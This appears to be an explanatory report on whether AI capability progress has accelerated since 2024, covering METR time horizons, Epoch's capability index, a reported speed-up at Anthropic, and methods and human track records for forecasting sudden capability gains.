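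The model with separate base and reasoning terms has not been fairly tested. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. By July, METR had declared its old tasks unreliable for the best models, so that series cannot show whether the flattening happened. Exponential growth at the long-run rate from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have reached about six hours by July. The February estimate for Opus 4.6 was already twice that, though its interval is wide enough to include six hours.

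Ge and colleagues also prove that in a simpler case, where capability is a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, capability grows exponentially at first, slows as each source of progress runs out, and levels off after the last. The growth rate of such a product can only fall, so it cannot explain the shorter doubling times since 2024. The full model can, because its reasoning term is added to 1 and can raise the growth rate when reasoning arrives. They present their work as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, but say that exponential growth may well continue.

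### A possible second break at Anthropic

Later evidence suggests another slope change, at least within one company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was also that progress had been about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

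Whether this looks like a level shift or a slope change depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate. Newer internal models continued the steeper line, which makes that reading much harder to defend, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, counts three internal models, so the distinction depends on very few points. Outsiders also cannot test those models.

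METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considers that figure very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the published version "is missing too much".

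There are two other objections to reading this as a change in the whole field. METR notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. Suppose the best score in the industry rises by a steady 14 points a year, and a company starts the year seven points behind and ends it level. The company has gained 21 points, which is 1.5 times the industry's rate and equals the lower end of METR's interval, even though the industry's rate has not changed. Catching up cannot explain a faster rate that continues once the company leads.

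### Whether the general rate is still rising

The ECI shows one speed-up in 2024 but no clear second one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data up to December 2025, found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. If the rate had doubled again across the industry in late 2025, the second estimate should have been clearly higher.

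These rates agree fairly well with METR's. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double about every 130 days, close to the four months in METR's chart. The agreement is not fully independent, because the rule was fitted to models that appear in both series.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. His November article adds evidence from work inside AI companies. At 80% success, he estimates that models can complete real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart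 implied.

This is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what models can do in ordinary research, but weaker evidence about whether progress had a break. OpenAI's data start in January 2026 and Google's cover a single period, so neither covers the time before reasoning models. As models improve, researchers may also give them harder and vaguer tasks of the same nominal length, which would hide some of the improvement.

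One narrower series may contain a new level shift. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. If it is 30 minutes, Astra would be about three years ahead of the prediction. That lead is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a jump, but larger than o1-preview's lead on the ECI.

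The timing fits the faster fall in OpenAI's training loss since February 2026, because an answer without written steps depends heavily on the model's parameters. But Astra solved nearly all the test tasks, so its horizon is hard to measure, and only later models can confirm a level shift.

### Why verdicts remain uncertain

ECI records are too rare to reveal moderate changes in the rate of progress quickly. Suppose six models set records at even intervals over a year, with a typical scatter of two points around a straight line. The standard error is then 2.4 points a year for that year's slope, and 3.4 for the difference between two such years. The rate would have to rise from 14 to about 21 points a year before chance became an unlikely explanation. A change as large as the one in 2024 would barely reach that threshold. The ECI therefore cannot rule out a smaller acceleration in 2026, and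 Naam's case against an acceleration rests partly on an absence of evidence.

Epoch AI notes that within a few months of late 2024, developers expanded reinforcement learning, models began to write out long reasoning, and users spent more computation on each answer. Plotting capability by date cannot separate the effects of these changes. Comparing models that share a base model, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, is more informative.

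A temporary burst is particularly hard to recognise. Suppose horizons usually double every seven months, but double every three and a half months for two years while developers rapidly expand a new training method, then return to the old rate. During those two years, the data show a slope change. Afterwards, they show a level shift, with horizons about 11 times as long as the old trend predicted, or two years ahead of it. Researchers can tell whether the change is in slope or level only with data from after the burst.

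The date of a break is also easy to choose with hindsight. Analysts have placed breaks in April 2024, September 2024 and October 2025. The April date is a problem for the view that reasoning models caused the acceleration, because it comes five months before o1-preview. If progress had already sped up in April, something else must have caused the first part of the acceleration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, came out in June 2024 and was well above the earlier trend.

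A stronger test would fix the metric, the date and the expected size of the change in advance, then use only later releases, so that no one could move the breakpoint afterward. For example, someone could now predict that Anthropic's index will keep rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate through 2027. A fall back to the old rate would be evidence of a burst.

### What a series for the natural sciences would need

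No comparable series appears to exist for physics, chemistry or biology. GPQA Diamond comes closest, with scores from 2023 to 2026 on unchanged questions. But its first scores are close to chance and its latest are close to the maximum, so it measures progress well only between those extremes. FrontierScience and Scientific Discovery Evaluation are harder, but their published results include few models from before o1.

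An item response model could put questions from different science benchmarks on one scale, an approach suggested by Epoch AI's mathematics index. This requires results for individual questions and benchmarks that overlap in difficulty and in the models tested. Laboratory planning and factual recall may need separate scales, since a single score could hide a break in one of them.

Someone would also have to run old models on new questions, which becomes harder every year. METR recalculated time horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Anyone with a copy of an open model such as DeepSeek-V3 can keep running it. A series of science scores from open models would lag behind the best commercial systems, but it could use the same harness, token limit and number of attempts throughout to test for a break at the arrival of reasoning models.

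The time a task takes people might not work as a scale of its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time predicted AI success poorly. In science, a model may take a minute to do a tedious calculation that would take a person a day, yet fail to choose the right control experiment, which takes an experienced biologist five minutes. Before interpreting a doubling of the time horizon, researchers would have to show that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

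Tasks whose answers are hard to check would matter most, because Epoch AI's three accelerating metrics largely omit them. Experts could grade a fixed sample of analyses and experimental plans each year without knowing which model wrote them. They would need to regrade some older answers each time, because a gradual change in their standards could otherwise look like a change in the models.

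## Whether a coming jump can be predicted

A sudden gain can be predictable. If a model is steadily improving at single steps, a researcher can predict that the share of ten-step derivations it completes will soon rise sharply. Even a gain of a few points can be unexpected if scores had been flat for years. A break in a trend therefore doesn't show whether anyone could have forecast it.

### Early methods for base models

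In 2023 and 2024, researchers developed three ways to forecast the capability gains from a larger pre-training run. All three start from models that score at or near chance, where an ordinary performance curve is flat and shows no trend to extrapolate.

The first, PassUntil, measures very small success rates. On a test with one attempt per question, a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 1,000 will usually both score zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) told such models apart by sampling answers to each question until r of them, usually one or two, passed an automatic check. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They gave up on a question after about 100,000 attempts.

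The inputs are these rates for a series of small models, and the output is a forecast for a larger one. If the loss on each token of the answer falls with model size in the usual way, the success rate is roughly

P = e^(−c/N^α),

where N is the number of parameters and the researchers fit c and α to the small models. In an invented series where each model is ten times the size of the last, the formula might give 0.001%, 5.6%, 49% and 84%. This looks like a jump, but ln(−ln P) falls by the same amount each time, so the first two models are enough to predict the others.

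Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest model's score on a set of short programming problems, with a deviation of 0.05%. This was a short extrapolation, because the next-largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and used about 40% as much training computation as the largest. On some other tasks, performance accelerated in a way their formula does not allow. The method also requires tasks on which guessing scores zero, so it cannot be used on GPQA.

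Slice-and-Sandwich does work on multiple-choice tests. Wu and Lo based it on their finding that small models' results on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. It has four steps:

1. Take only models below the threshold at which scores take off, and sort the questions into easy, medium and hard by those models' results.
2. Fit one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option.
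3. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them.
4. Convert the average into accuracy, using the relation between the two measures among the small models.

The resulting forecast anticipated the rise on MMLU, which an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy missed. But Wu and Lo located the threshold by eye, at about 3 × 10²² FLOP for MMLU, before deciding which models to leave out. A forecaster working at the time would not have known where the threshold was, or that the easy questions needed a much more flexible curve than the hard ones. The result is good evidence that small models' answers contained signs of the coming rise, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted when it would happen.

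The third method uses fine-tuning to bring the threshold within reach of weaker models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a model trained on examples of a task starts to improve at a higher pre-training loss than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt. More training examples move the threshold further. They described this with

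E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where E is the loss at which performance starts to rise, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C come from the data. Suppose the threshold is at a loss of 2.12 with 10,000 examples, 2.03 with 1,000 and 1.94 with 100. Continuing the pattern to the five examples in an ordinary prompt gives about 1.82. Scaling laws for pre-training then show how large a model must be to reach that loss.

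Using saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, Snell and colleagues predicted loss thresholds that only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had clearly crossed. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true values. That margin is fairly wide, since in another of their examples a difference of 0.15 separates a 70-billion-parameter model from a 325-billion-parameter one.

| Benchmark | Furthest successful forecast, in training computation | Warning if computation grows fivefold a year |
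|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

Forecasts can reach much further once a model has begun to improve on a task. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted results on such tasks across a thousandfold increase in computation. The most ambitious forecast by Snell and colleagues was for a difficult programming benchmark on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that models trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, but they had no model of that size to test.

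### A warning sign during training

Even when the model size at which an ability appears can be forecast well, the point in training at which it appears can vary with the random seed, as Baherwani and colleagues found. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) looked for a warning sign inside the network by training 30 tiny language models that differed only in their seeds. Each model learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A simpler mechanism, which attends to the previous token, formed a median of 975 steps earlier.

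Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new runs. The predicted interval contained the step at which copying appeared in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 in a different artificial language. Later experiments showed that the gap between the warning and copying grows with the length of the process, with copying appearing at about 1.19 times the step of the warning. After a warning at step 5,000, copying would be expected near step 5,950. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

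The warning can also be false. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for something other than copying, and the warning sign appeared in all ten runs where the model could never learn to copy. Adding a second condition, based on the model's early copying behaviour, removed the false alarms. A forecaster must therefore understand how an ability develops before choosing what to monitor. Researchers understand this for copying, but not for a skill like choosing a control experiment.

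### Forecasts for reinforcement learning

Methods based on pre-training loss work poorly for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's abilities while that loss stays the same. How often the model already succeeds is a more direct guide. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models with a higher pass@k on a mathematics test before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

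Knowing that a model has all the skills a task requires is not enough to predict a jump. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, in 64 attempts per problem. After the same reinforcement learning, two models still scored zero, while Gemma-3-1B averaged 48%.

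Gemma's training logs helped explain the difference. Before training, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about 0.005% (6 in 128,000 attempts). At that rate, a test with 9,600 attempts has a 64% chance of producing no successes. The test problems had given no sign that Gemma would improve, but a larger sample might have.

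Qu also created the conditions for a jump. After 100 examples of combined operations, one of the models that had stayed at zero solved 6% of the problems on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. Some models improved even though they failed isolated tests of the second operation, so Qu does not claim that testing skills separately adds anything to measuring complete solutions. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect stalls. When only the final answer earns a reward, improving greatly on the base model can, in the worst case, require exponentially many graded attempts.

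A forecaster may also want to know which problems will improve. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared 18 training runs of two small models, mostly using reinforcement learning, on competition mathematics problems that the starting models rarely solved. Independent runs from the same starting model improved on largely the same problems, so there was a stable pattern to predict.

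Measures available before training explained only a minority of the predictable variation in gains. For one starting model, the best measure was a larger model's success rate, which had a correlation of 0.52 with the gains. Even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.95, because the gains are noisy. This success rate therefore explained (0.52/0.95)², or 30%, of the predictable variation. For the other starting model, the figure was 24%.

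Gains in an earlier training run predicted those in a new run better than all the advance measures combined. The correlation was 0.52 for one starting model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the combined measures. But the two starting models improved on largely different problems, and their gains had a correlation of only 0.25. A developer training an entirely new base model has no such earlier run to use.

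### Human forecasts and their outcomes

People can consider things these methods leave out, such as what developers plan to work on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 people with results at the end of 2025. Most worked or studied in AI, had only a few years' experience and expected rapid progress.

| Benchmark | Initial score | Median forecast | Outcome |
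|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but it is not evidence that people foresaw the jump. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the score to 24% when the survey's organisers updated its reference figures, so some respondents needed to predict only the remaining 17 points.

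On the question closest to natural science, the median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. However, OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and the randomised trial of laboratory work found no benefit from mid-2025 models.

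The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a clearer underestimate. In late 2025 the institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems.

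That set had only 15 problems, so five correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. According to a comment under the institute's post, the leading models had previously solved one problem each, but three between them. The record rose from 7% to 33%, while the share of problems solved by at least one model rose only from 20% to 33%. Using the second measure would have made both this result and Gemini 3 Pro's record on FrontierMath Tier 4 less surprising.

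*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A secondary account, AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, puts the chance by 2030 at 20%. It also gives a figure of 23% for FrontierMath being solved by 2030, but does not make clear whether this is a probability or a share of experts.

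By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, and OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof. If reviewers confirm the proof, an event that the panel considered unlikely before 2030 will have happened less than a year after the paper. One event does not discredit a 20% forecast, since one in five events given that probability should happen. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Together these results suggest that forecasters tend to expect slower progress than occurs.

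Experts have not agreed on how to correct for that bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records the disagreement over how predictable sudden gains are, and finds little consensus on whether progress will level off, continue or accelerate. Projections outside software are scarce. Even the report's description of existing abilities soon became outdated. It listed mathematics and science problems that require novel insight as something most experts agreed AI could not solve, but before the end of the year models had produced several results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

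### What a forecaster can state about one scientific task

For a particular task, a forecaster can test current models instead of relying on a general trend. Suppose a chemist wants to know when a model will be able to work out the structures of unknown compounds from their spectra, a task with ten dependent steps. The chemist would first measure how often a current model succeeds. If it gets 2 structures right in 1,000 attempts, its success rate is about 0.2%. If it gets none right, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

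Testing each step separately can show how sudden a gain would be. Suppose the model is 95% reliable on eight steps and 5.5% reliable on the other two, which gives the observed 0.2% rate of complete solutions. Raising one weak step to 95% would increase that rate to only 3.5%, but raising the second as well would increase it to 60%. The forecaster can therefore predict that a jump will follow the second improvement, but not when. Qu proposes a related test for less orderly tasks, in which a researcher supplies the first part of a correct solution and measures how often the model completes the rest.

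The number of steps in a problem is by itself a poor guide to gains. For one of Duan's starting models, labels for each problem's topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and similar features explained only 2% of the predictable variation in gains. How the particular model handles those steps matters more.

To check whether the model lacks knowledge, the chemist can give it reference spectra and repeat the test. If a weak step then becomes reliable, a search tool or a larger model may be enough to cause the jump. If the step stays weak, the model probably has trouble applying the information, and more facts will not help much.

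Developers can fix the weak steps faster when results are easy to check. For this task, software can compare proposed structures with those of thousands of known compounds, so a sudden gain is more likely than on a task that needs laboratory tests.

The date remains the hardest part to predict, because it also depends on which tasks developers choose to train for. The chemist can still make a forecast that others can check, such as a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 some model will identify at least 25 of 50 unpublished compounds, with one attempt each, in a fixed harness, for at most $10 per compound.
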